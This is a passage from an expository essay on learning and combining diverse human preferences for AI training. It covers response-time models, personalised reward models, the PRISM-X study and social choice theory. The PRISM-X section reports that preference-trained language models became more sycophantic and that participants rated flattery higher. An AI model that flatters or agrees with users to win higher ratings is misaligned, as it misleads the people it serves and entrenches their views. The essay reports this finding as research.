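and the solution is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)). If v equals the utility difference, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a choice sensitivity of 2a. The mean signed choice is 2P − 1, so the mean time is (a/v) × (2P − 1), or a² when v is zero.

In the 90/10 example, a threshold of 0.5 gives the usual choice sensitivity of 1. The table measures time in units of 100 seconds:

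| | Majority | Minority, if answer 2 is worth −3 | Minority, if answer 2 is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift towards answer 2 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −10.5 |
| Chance of picking answer 2 | 62% | 2.9% | 0.003% |
| Mean signed choice | 0.245 | −0.941 | −1.000 |
| Mean time | 0.245 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Signed choice / time | 1 | −7 | −21 |

The choice probability levels off as preferences get stronger, but the ratio in the last row stays proportional to the utility difference. Someone in the minority takes about 13 seconds to choose if answer 2 is worth −3 to them and about 5 seconds if it is worth −10. If the model is right, ten timed choices by one person would usually be enough to tell these cases apart, whereas it would take about a hundred untimed ones.

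### Preferences without an error law

The drift-diffusion model makes strong assumptions about errors, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume much less. They assume that the utility difference between two options fluctuates, and that a person responds faster the further that difference is from zero at that moment. They don't need to know how much faster, or how the fluctuations are distributed.

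Suppose someone picks x more often than y. If y were nevertheless better on average, the rarer choices of y would have to come from moments when y seemed far better, so they would be fast. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y if the following holds for every time t, where p is the share of choices of x:

share of y choices made by time t ≤ p / (1 − p) × share of x choices made by time t

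Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives the simpler condition that, up to any given moment, people have chosen y no more often than x.

In the earlier case, x seems better by 1 unit 60% of the time and y seems better by 4 the other 40%. The choices of y come first, so y leads early on and the condition fails. The method is then inconclusive, which is better than wrongly concluding that x is preferred. It would also be inconclusive for the 90/10 population, where the fastest choices are mostly the minority's choices of answer 1. But those choices would still be the fastest if answer 2 were worth −3. The condition can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the order of the times, which doesn't show how large the minority's loss is.

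Developers can compare the strength of preferences if they assume that the fluctuations are symmetric around the true utility difference, d. The realised difference then exceeds 2d as often as it falls below zero, which is a share 1 − p of the time, where p is the share of choices that go to the better option. Because larger differences produce faster choices, the fastest (1 − p)/p of the choices of the better option must come from moments when the difference was above 2d. So if someone picks one option 80% of the time, the developer should look at the 25th percentile of the times for that option. If they pick it 60% of the time, the developer should use the 67th percentile. When two pairs are compared this way, the one with the longer time has the smaller utility difference, which comparing means or medians would not guarantee.

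### Happiness surveys

The same reasoning can help with survey answers, where rankings may depend on how researchers relabel the scale. Liu and Netzer (2023) propose in *Happy Times* that researchers use response times to detect differences in happiness between people who tick the same box. If people who quickly answer "happy" tend to be happier than those who hesitate, researchers can use the times to infer how happiness varies among people who gave that answer.

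Suppose that at every moment more people in group A than in group B have answered "happy", and fewer have answered "unhappy". If happiness affects speed in the same way in both groups, group A is happier on average under any rescaling of happiness. This holds even if happiness doesn't follow a normal distribution.

Liu and Netzer tested the link between response speed and strength of feeling in an online survey that followed up some answers with a more detailed question. People who then chose an extreme answer, such as "very happy", had answered the original question faster. The difference was statistically clear but accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in response times in their regressions. Timing may therefore help compare large groups, but one person's response time reveals very little about how happy they are.

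Benkert and colleagues used the same data to ask whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. Reported happiness flattens out at higher incomes, but this might be because people are reluctant to use the top of the scale. Using response times, they clearly rejected the hypothesis that each extra amount of income adds more happiness than the last, and didn't reject the opposite hypothesis. This supports the usual view that the gains shrink, but doesn't prove it, and the result depends on assumptions about how response speed varies with happiness at different incomes.

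### One person and many timed choices

Developers need estimates that also work for answers nobody has compared. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, build such a method on the ratio v/a. Write z for a signed choice, t for its time and g for the ratio that a model predicts for that pair. Their method picks the model with the lowest average of

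t × g² / 2 − z × g

For a single pair, the value is lowest when g equals the mean signed choice divided by the mean time. If the model can represent the true ratio for every pair, that ratio also minimises the average across all pairs. The method doesn't need the full distribution of times, and it still works if the evidence starts from a random point whose average is zero. When the drift is a weighted sum of known features, Echenique and colleagues prove that the expected squared error in the drift shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of choices.

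They tested the method on a 2019 experiment by Amasino and colleagues, in which 100 people chose between an amount of money now and $10 later. They fitted a separate model to 100 of each person's choices and used it to predict about 40 more. The error rate was 6.3% with response times and 7.5% without, a difference of about half a choice per person. Including response times also raised the estimated patience of about 90% of the participants.

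The predicted choice times suggest that the drift-diffusion model fits imperfectly. About 95% of actual times were within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the model were exactly right, about 70% to 85% would be. Actual times therefore varied less than the fitted model implied.

### One timed choice from each of many people

The ratio doesn't give the right average when people disagree. In the 90/10 example, the mean signed choice is 0.120 and the mean time is 0.225. Dividing the first by the second and multiplying by a gives a utility difference of 0.27 in favour of answer 2, although answer 1 is better by 0.6 on average. The pooled ratio weights each person's drift by the time they take, so people with strong preferences count for less because they decide quickly.

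Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reverse this weighting. They multiply each signed choice by a weight that depends on its time, then average the results. The weight is close to a/t − 1/a for fast choices and falls rapidly towards zero for slow ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the weight is 8 for a choice made after 5 seconds, 3 after 10 seconds and 0.31 after 25 seconds.

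Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weighting whose average equals a person's drift, whatever that drift is. In the 90/10 example, members of the minority contribute −10.5 on average and members of the majority contribute 0.5, so the population average is the correct −0.6. The estimate needs only one anonymous choice from each person. If the developer knew the threshold, about 300 people would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.3.

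The developer also has to estimate the threshold, and Echenique and colleagues do this from the fastest responses. Drift has little effect over a very short time, so the frequency of very fast choices indicates how far away the threshold is. They average e^(−λt) over all choices for a large λ, so that slow responses contribute almost nothing, and repeat this with 4λ to cancel the main error. As the number of people grows, the estimated threshold and the estimated average both converge to the true values if everyone has the same threshold and very strong preferences are sufficiently rare.

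The result extends to linear utilities over known features. With unlimited data, a developer could then find the answer with the highest average utility, so the distortion would be 1. No method can guarantee this with one untimed choice per person. The proof doesn't establish how many people a developer would need, and Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold estimate converges slowly.

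They simulated between 1,000 and 10 million choices. As the number of choices grew, the error of the timed method kept falling, while that of the Bradley–Terry method levelled off above zero. They also returned to the money experiment, mixing the choices of 98 people without identifying who made them. The target was the average of the preferences they had estimated separately for each participant. With 5,000 choices, the timed estimate was about 4 degrees from the target's direction, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for the choice-only estimate. So the improvement holds in real data, but those choices involved only an amount of money and a delay. People can take in both at a glance, which they can't do with two long answers from a language model.

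### Ranking comparisons by speed

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, test the use of response times from comparisons of language model answers. They group comparisons whose response times should be roughly comparable, such as those made by one annotator. Within each group, they rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest, rather than relying on exact times, and train a reward model to reproduce that ranking.

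Write s for the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The training places an extra item with s fixed at 0 at the bottom of each ranking. It then treats the ranking as a series of choices of the strongest remaining item, where the chance of picking a comparison is

e^s / (sum of e^s over the items not yet ranked)

For a faster comparison with s = 1.7 and a slower one with s = 0.5, the probability of the observed ranking is 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42. Increasing this probability pushes both chosen answers above the rejected ones and favours a wider gap in the faster comparison. If a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes e^s / (e^s + 1), the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

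In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% as much data. On MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model answers, response times didn't improve the reward model, even though Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length. They suggest that the timing was too noisy because annotators also had to record how strong their preference was, rate several qualities and give reasons.

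The method did better when it measured the strength of a preference by agreement among four annotators instead of by how fast they chose. With agreement, it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. With annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference, it raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. But when the method uses agreement, it treats an even split as a weak preference, even if all four annotators feel strongly.

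Grouping by annotator removes any sign that one person cares more than another overall, as does adjusting everyone's ratings to the same average and spread. ResponseRank is therefore better suited to learning which of an annotator's preferences are strong than to weighing one annotator's gains against another's losses.

### Reading and distraction

Most annotators spend some of the recorded time reading. Suppose everyone in the 90/10 example reads for 20 seconds before weighing the answers, and the developer counts the reading as decision time. Even with the right threshold, the estimated average difference shrinks from −0.6 to about −0.01, because almost every choice now looks slow.

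Echenique and colleagues can correct for a delay that is the same for everyone. They estimate the delay and the threshold together, using three values of λ instead of two, and then subtract the delay from each response time. They leave delays that vary between people to future work. For long texts, they suggest including length as another feature that affects the drift. This can represent a preference for longer answers, but not a text that slows people down whichever answer they prefer, because drift always favours one of the two answers.

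Differences in reading speed are easier to handle if the developer can identify the annotator. ResponseRank compares each person's response times only with their own. Benkert and colleagues adjust each person's times using their speed on a baseline question, but point out that this fails if one group finds the main question more confusing than another does. In a study of 30 people choosing phone contracts, *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes each person's baseline speed in the statistical model. All these corrections lose the advantage of being able to use a single anonymous choice.

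Distraction is a different problem because it slows only some of a person's choices. Someone who strongly rejects an answer but stops to take a phone call looks almost indifferent. Ranking comparisons by response time limits the damage, since an extremely long time can only move a comparison to the bottom of its group. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that, when utility fluctuations are symmetric, their condition tolerates random delays that are independent of the preference and don't systematically reverse the link between speed and strength of preference.

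### Caution and difficulty

People also differ in their threshold, which is how much evidence they want before deciding, and the 2026 estimate of the common threshold then converges to the lowest one in the population. Suppose the minority in the 90/10 example has a threshold of 1 and the majority has a threshold of 0.5. The developer estimates 0.5 for everyone, so the minority's slower choices count for about 3.8 each instead of 10.5. The estimated average difference becomes 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.07, so answer 2 wrongly comes out ahead.

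Careless annotators could do even more damage. If a few people click almost immediately, the lowest threshold is close to zero, and with enough data the estimate also approaches zero. All the considered choices then get almost no weight. A developer would have to remove the careless clicks first, without removing the quick answers of people who felt strongly.

Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating separate thresholds for groups the developer can observe, such as people using different interfaces or doing different tasks. This works if caution is similar within each group. With many timed choices per person, the developer could estimate each person's threshold. The choice probability gives a × v and the ratio gives v / a, so dividing the first by the second gives a².

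Like untimed choices, timing data of this kind can't separate a weak preference from a hard comparison. Benkert and colleagues note that people choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip with an extra dollar, although only a dollar is at stake. In the drift-diffusion model, a harder comparison lowers the drift just as a smaller utility difference does, so both produce the same pattern of choices and times. Speed may also vary because some people decide by instinct and others by reflection, regardless of how much they care.

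The same ambiguity affects comparisons between people. The 2026 paper assumes that drift equals the utility difference for everyone. If one person's drift were twice another's for the same utility difference, perhaps because they know the subject better, the method would count their preferences twice as heavily. Even perfect measurements of everyone's threshold and reading speed wouldn't reveal the mistake, because a knowledgeable person with a mild preference can produce exactly the same choices and times as a less knowledgeable person with a strong one.

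## Can a system learn each person's preferences from a few answers?

A chatbot can give different people different answers. In the 90/10 example, where answer 2 offends a minority, the best single answer is answer 1, with an average utility of 0.5. If the majority got answer 2 and the minority got answer 1, the average would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. But the developer would have to find out who is in the minority, and most people will answer only a few questions.

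A few questions are enough if the developer already knows how much utility each group gets from each answer. Giving someone answer 2 instead of answer 1 raises their utility by 0.5 if they belong to the majority and lowers it by 10.5 if they don't, so it raises expected utility only if their chance of being in the minority is below 0.5/11, or about 4.5%. A new user has a 10% chance of being in the minority, so they should get answer 1. But members of the minority almost never pick answer 2, so anyone who picks it is almost certainly in the majority. Asking everyone to compare the answers once, and giving answer 2 to those who pick it, raises average utility to 0.78. Asking three times, and giving answer 2 to anyone who picks it at least once, raises it to 0.93.

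Learning how much each group values the answers is harder. One member of the minority would have to choose answer 1 about 270 times in a row before the developer could be confident that answer 2 has the lower average utility. But if 27 people have the same utilities, ten choices from each of them provide the same evidence. The methods in this section all rely on combining evidence from different people in this way. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that human feedback covers only a few of the possible answers and comes from a small sample of people, so a reward model has to generalise to answers and people it has no data on.

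### Grouping people by their answers

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, assume that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own reward model. Their learning procedure, expectation–maximization, alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting the reward models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use a version with these steps:

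1. Choose a number of groups and start with one rough reward model for each.
2. For each person, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that person's answers. Multiply this by the group's assumed share of the population, and assign the person to the group with the highest result.
3. Refit each reward model to the answers of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Kim and colleagues do this eight times.

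Short records lead to mistakes in step 2. Suppose everyone in the 90/10 example compares the two answers three times, and both reward models are already correct. A member of the majority picks answer 1 all three times with probability 0.38³, or about 5%. Multiplying by the majority's share gives 0.048, compared with 0.1 for the minority, so the procedure assigns anyone who picks answer 1 all three times to the minority. About a third of these people would belong to the majority. Answers to other questions would help separate the two groups.

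When a group is small, its reward model can also fit the quirks of the few people in it. Kim and colleagues therefore count everyone else's answers in each group too, with a weight of 0.05 instead of 1.

Once the groups have reward models, MaxMin-RLHF trains one language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues compare this with ordinary RLHF, whose single reward model reproduces the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. They prove a lower bound on the mismatch between this reward model and a group's own, which rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences more distinctive. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted concise ones. Ordinary RLHF made the reviews very positive but not concise.

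But a group can also contain a minority. Suppose the answers in the data differ mostly in length, and the procedure finds one group that likes long answers and another that likes short ones. If the people offended by answer 2 make up a tenth of each group, both reward models put answer 2 ahead by 0.24, the same margin as a single reward model. Protecting the worst-served group doesn't help these people, because the procedure didn't identify them as a group. Adding more groups might reveal them, but would leave less data to fit each reward model.

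### Few answers with many mistakes

Kim and colleagues tested grouping on four simulated walking robots. Their 30 users were computer programs that labelled short stretches of movement as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled a movement good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Each user supplied only 50 or 100 labels. In some runs, added errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

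Without added errors in the labels, three or five groups gave the best results on all four robots, both for average utility and for the average among the worst-off 30% of users. They did better than either one reward model for everybody or a separate one for each user. The pattern largely held when the labels contained errors. It was also important to assign people to groups while fitting the reward models. With five groups, this approach scored 0.54 on a standard measure of how well the groups separated users with different weights, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, which estimated each user's preferences first and grouped users afterwards.

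Having only a few groups also makes testing easier. In the United States, medical exoskeletons need software validation and clinical evaluation. A company could do this for five versions of the control software, but could hardly do it for thousands of personal versions.

The study supports grouping when each person supplies little data, but its users were simpler than real people. They all had the same threshold for "good", and their weights always added up to 1, so nobody had more at stake overall than anyone else. With many more labels per person, separate reward models might perform as well as grouping.

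### Profiles and personal weights

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden variable for each person. This variable can take a continuous range of values, so it doesn't force everyone into one of a few types, as groups do. A neural network called an encoder converts a few comparisons by one person into a probability distribution over the variable. The reward model then scores answers using both the text and a value drawn from the distribution.

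Training fits the encoder and the reward model together to make each person's choices probable, with a penalty when the encoder's distribution moves away from a standard starting distribution. The penalty keeps the estimate for someone with little evidence close to that of a typical person. A new user only has to make a few comparisons, and the developer doesn't need to retrain anything. The width of the distribution shows how uncertain the estimate is, so the system can choose the questions that would narrow the distribution most.

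Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed existing ones by 10–25% on language datasets with conflicting preferences. When Kim and colleagues adapted the method to their robots, it did worse than grouping. They attribute this to the small number of labels per user, but they also had to rebuild the method for a different kind of feedback, so the comparison may understate how well it works.

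A simpler design gives everyone the same reward components but different weights:

score of answer y for person i = wᵢ₁ × c₁(y) + wᵢ₂ × c₂(y) + … + wᵢK × cK(y)

The developer learns the components c₁ to cK from everybody's data, and each person needs only K weights. PAL, LoRe and methods based on "reward features" all use versions of this idea. With two components and no errors in the answers, a person's weights define a direction on a circle, and each well-chosen comparison halves the range of possible directions. Five comparisons narrow the range from 360 degrees to about 11. They don't reveal how large the weights are, so the strength of the person's preferences remains unknown. If someone cares about a quality that none of the shared components captures, no number of answers will reveal it. This is most likely to happen to people with unusual concerns, because their data have little influence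 on the components.

The same idea works inside a language model. P-RLHF, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, combines shared lists of numbers according to each person's weights and places the result in front of the prompt, where it acts like ten extra words. Training uses a version of DPO that fits each comparison twice, once with the annotator's own weights and once with a generic set. New users get the generic set until they have supplied some data.

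### Reward models that vote like the public

All these designs need records of who gave which answer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the share of people who preferred each response in a pair. The method trains a small set of reward models and gives each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score the first response higher equals the share of people who prefer it.

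Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 50% prefer A to C. The table shows the best possible fit with one, two and three reward models:

| Rankings and weights | A over B | B over C | A over C | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (100%) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |
| A, B, C (67%); C, B, A (33%) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0.016 |
| A, B, C (50%); C, A, B (30%); B, C, A (20%) | 80% | 70% | 50% | 0 |

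In the last row, A beats B under the first two rankings, whose weights add up to 80%. B beats C under the first and third (70%), and A beats C only under the first (50%).

Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models is always enough for a good approximation, however many people there are, because a random sample can represent a large population, as in opinion polling. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people into k reward models, the expected squared error for a pair with win rate p would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01. In practice, developers don't have anyone's full preferences to copy. Even with one prompt and known win rates, finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so computer scientists don't expect any fast method to work in every case.

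The practical method adds one reward model at a time. The first learns to match the vote shares, and each later one learns to match the remaining errors. After each addition, the developer recalculates all the weights. Halpern and colleagues tried this with up to eight reward models on four datasets in which several annotators, or AI models in one case, had judged every pair. Sets of two to four models often had a lower error than any single model could achieve when counted as one vote. That comparison favours the sets, because a single vote can predict only 0% or 100%, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model predicts percentages in between.

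A calibrated set doesn't show which groups exist, because very different populations can produce the same win rates. It also counts people's mistakes as opinions. In the 90/10 example, it would give 56% of the weight to a reward model that prefers answer 2 and 44% to one that prefers answer 1. Of that 44%, 34 percentage points come from members of the majority who chose the answer they value less.

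The developer can train a language model on each reward model, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. Some reward models might represent extreme views, and Halpern and colleagues show that removing the worst outliers has a limited effect on calibration. But they measure outliers by how often a reward model disagrees with the population, so removing them could also remove the views of a small minority with a good reason to object.

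### Personalised training with real people

Most tests of personalisation use simulated users. PRISM, collected in 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries, is one of the few large sources of data from real people. Participants described themselves and how they wanted AI systems to behave, then talked with some of 21 language models. They rated answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100, without seeing the numbers. They gave 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. The samples from the UK and the US match those countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

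Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back to test models trained on their ratings. The 530 people who returned, from 52 countries, each talked with four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised with P-RLHF | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained with DPO on everyone's ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
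| Unmodified (Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta) | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the user in its instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on everyone's pooled ratings, without any personalisation. Personalisation added about 1.5 points out of 100. This difference was statistically significant for ratings, but not when participants ranked the four models after the full conversations. Hypothetical prices followed a similar pattern. Participants said they would pay 43 cents more per week for the personalised model than for the unmodified one, and 33 cents more for the model trained on pooled ratings.

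Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalised, because people with different preferences also ask about different things. If participants returned to their old topics, the pooled model could match their preferences from the topic alone. The small difference therefore doesn't show that people mostly want the same answers. The models that used written descriptions may have done poorly partly because they gave shorter answers, which participants liked less. The researchers expect descriptions to work better with more capable models.

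Participants ranked their highest-rated model first in only 68.8% of cases. This inconsistency limits how accurately any method can appear to predict individual preferences.

One objection to personalisation is that it can reinforce what people already believe. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small partly for this reason. PRISM-X provides some evidence of how this might happen. Both kinds of preference training made the models more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree) by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rated sycophantic conversations higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. More sycophancy from the model also predicted more from the user in the next turn, and vice versa. But models trained on pooled ratings became more sycophantic too, so personalisation wasn't the only cause, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone's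 views changed.

### Where simulated users differ

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users. They gave GPT‑4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each participant's profile and had it play that person. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants, but they picked the individual participant's favourite in only 32% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. When GPT‑4o instead ranked the models from transcripts of the participant's own conversations, it picked the favourite in 40% of cases.

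| | Real participants | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| First model in the list ranked best | 24% | 45% |
| Last model in the list ranked best | 29% | 7% |
| Flattery and agreement (1–10) | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Natural, informal style (1–10) | 7.3 | 2.3 |

Simulated users often raised general topics of debate, such as remote work or a universal basic income. Only real participants raised some politically sensitive subjects, including abortion and immigration to the UK. Real participants' conversations also varied more from person to person than simulated ones, and this difference was largest when the subject was emotional wellbeing.

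Simulation can therefore help a developer find the method that people like best on average, but it is poor evidence that a method serves each person well. Newer models and specially trained simulators may do better, and Kirk and colleagues present their results as limits of a simple, widely used approach.

### Choosing whom to question

If AI models can predict some people's preferences better than others', a developer should ask real people where the predictions are worst. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a developer who can afford human answers for only 20% of comparisons and uses AI predictions for the rest. For each person, they define label quality as 1 minus the average squared error of that person's labels. A human answer counts as error-free. The value of asking someone another question is then roughly

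expected improvement in label quality × priority weight × (current label quality + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer sets the priority weight, for example to favour the people a product is meant for. The number ρ controls how much extra weight the method gives to people whose labels are currently poor. With ρ = 1, only the improvement and the priority weight matter. With ρ = −5, the same improvement counts 2.5 times as much for someone with a label quality of 0.7 as for someone at 0.9. The method asks the most valuable question next, then updates the label quality of the person who answered.

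Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of fictional people with artificial preferences. In the African collection, average label quality was 82% with AI predictions alone, 86% with randomly chosen questions and 90% with their method. For the worst-represented tenth of people, the figures were 77%, 82% and 87%. Language models trained on the resulting labels improved 75–86% as much as they would have with a complete set of correct labels.

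The priority settings strongly affected whose labels improved. When the researchers doubled the priority weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people and set ρ to 1, that tenth received over a third of the questions. Its label quality rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the average for everyone fell. But the choice of settings made a difference of at most 0.13 percentage points to how well the trained language models predicted preferences in the two collections tested. Better selection of questions clearly helped, but there is little sign that favouring a group makes the final model better at predicting that group's preferences.

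The method also relies on AI models to identify people whose preferences the AI predicts badly. Suppose the model that supplies the labels and the models that check it all give someone a 90% chance of preferring an answer, when the true chance is 10%. The estimated squared error is 0.09, but the actual squared error is 0.73. The method would then give this person low priority for questioning. Asking everyone a few randomly chosen questions would help uncover such cases.

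### When everyone gets the same answer

Personal reward models can't avoid conflicts when a decision applies to everybody, such as a rule about what a public chatbot refuses to discuss. If the 90/10 population has to share one answer, it can't reach the average of 0.95, and the best it can get is 0.5, from answer 1. Accurate personal utilities would identify that answer, but the developer would still have to decide whether to add them, multiply them or go by the lowest. *MPO* (2025), a paper on combining models trained for different preferences, describes MaxMin-RLHF as giving priority to the reward on which the model performs worst. A developer who learns several reward models can choose a different rule.

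The scores must also keep the information that the rule needs. Comparisons don't determine the scale of a person's rewards, so scores can be much larger for some users than for others, which Poddar and colleagues found disrupted training. They solved this by bounding the scores with a method based on pairwise classification. Bounded scores work well when each user gets their own answer, because only the order of that user's options matters. But if a developer scores answer 2 by each person's chance of picking it and averages these bounded scores over the 90/10 population, the result is 56%, the same win rate that made answer 2 look better.

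## On what common scale can different people's utilities be combined?

Suppose a developer knows everything that each person's choices, including choices between gambles, could reveal about their utilities. The developer can then compare all of one person's gains and losses, but each person's utilities still have an arbitrary zero point and unit. If we divide the minority's utilities in the 90/10 example by 20, each member's loss from answer 2 falls from 10.5 to about 0.53, and answer 2 becomes better on average by about 0.4. If the minority's choice sensitivity is unknown, the developer can't use their choices to rule out this rescaling.

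### Arrow's theorem and Sen's diagnosis

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a single ranking for the whole group. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe the conditions he set:

- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent ranking.
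- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two options (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's strict preferences decide the group ranking, whatever anyone else wants.

One response is to give up independence, as the Borda count does. Many rules do this, and they can each pick a different winner. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. C wins under Borda, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. A wins if the option with the fewest first places is eliminated and its supporters' votes go to their next choice. B wins under ranked pairs, which breaks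 the majority cycle by ignoring its narrowest result, A's 12–11 win over B.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory collective choices. But learning how strongly each person feels doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a rule compares options A and B using only each person's utilities for those two options, it has two numbers per person. Changing a person's zero point and unit can turn 3 and 1 into 100 and 99, or any other two numbers in the same order. If such changes can't affect the rule's result, the rule can use only the order, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

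The missing information is how one person's utilities compare with another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that richer information about welfare is the most promising way to escape Arrow's result. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning.

### What each kind of comparison permits

Different welfare functions need different comparisons. The table keeps Arrow's other conditions and shows how much we could change people's utilities without changing the available information:

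| Available information | Changes that make no difference | Example of a permitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any increasing transformation, different for each person | Dictatorship |
| Intensity within each person | A different zero point and unit for each person | Dictatorship |
| Comparable gains and losses | A different zero point for each person, but one unit for all | Sum |
| Comparable levels | The same increasing transformation for everyone | Minimum |

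If both levels and differences of utility are comparable across people, the developer can use the sum, the minimum or a compromise between them. The product, or Nash welfare, needs a meaningful zero point for each person, such as their utility if they got no answer, but not a common unit.

Suppose one option gives two people utilities of (2, 2) and another gives them (3, 1). We can then change the second person's scale and see which rules change their verdict:

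| Utilities compared | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) and (3, 1) | 4 and 4 | 4 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| Second person's utilities tripled: (2, 6) and (3, 3) | 8 and 6 | 12 and 9 | 2 and 3 |
| 10 added to them: (2, 12) and (3, 11) | 14 and 14 | 24 and 33 | 2 and 3 |

Tripling one person's utilities breaks the tie between the sums and reverses the ranking by minimum, but the first option's product is still a third larger than the second's. Adding 10 to that person's utilities instead leaves the sums tied and reverses the rankings by minimum and by product.

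The rules also reflect different views of fairness. The sum is the same no matter who gets the utility. Under the product, doubling one person's utility makes up for halving another's, which favours equal outcomes, but the rule doesn't work when utilities are negative. The minimum ranks utilities of (2, 2) above (1.9, 1000). MaxMin-RLHF applies the minimum to groups, so it needs utility levels that can be compared between groups, and these can't be inferred from choices.

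### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles and society's preferences all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

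The two options above show why the product and minimum fail. A coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives each person an expected utility of 2, so both people are indifferent between the toss and (2, 2) for certain, and society must be too. But however the coin lands, the minimum is 1 and the product is 3, while (2, 2) has a minimum of 2 and a product of 4. Only the sum is the same in both cases, at 4.

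Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society may reasonably care about how it reaches an outcome. If two equally sick people need the only dose of a medicine, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to the first, although the expected sum of utilities is the same.

Another objection is that the theorem does not determine the weights. Doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight produces the same social ranking, so equal weights have no definite meaning until each person's unit of utility is fixed. Harsanyi proposed imagining an equal chance of being each person. This gives everyone equal weight, but the person imagining it must already be able to compare one person's life with another's.

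The comparison doesn't always have to be precise. In the 90/10 example, the minority's total loss from answer 2 is about 2.3 times the majority's total gain, so answer 1 remains better unless the developer has overstated the minority's utilities, relative to the majority's, by more than that factor. This approach, which Sen called partial comparability, can settle cases with very unequal stakes even if nobody can agree on an exact scale.

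### The comparison hidden in standard training

Standard training already weighs people against each other, because under the Bradley–Terry formula more consistent choices imply stronger preferences. Suppose one person prefers answer 2 by 1 unit and another prefers answer 1 by 1 unit, so the two answers have the same average utility. The first person has a choice sensitivity of 1 and picks answer 2 in 73% of comparisons. The second has a sensitivity of 4 and picks it in 1.8%.

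If a developer fits a separate reward model to each person and assumes a sensitivity of 1 for both, the fitted differences are 1 and −4. Their average is −1.5 instead of 0, because the second person counts four times as much. A single reward model fitted to both people's choices has a smaller bias, because the second person moves the win rate only about twice as far from 50% as the first does. Answer 2 wins 37.5% of the pooled comparisons, which gives a score difference of −0.51.

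The second person may simply have read more carefully or known more about the subject, which the developer can't tell from a higher stake.

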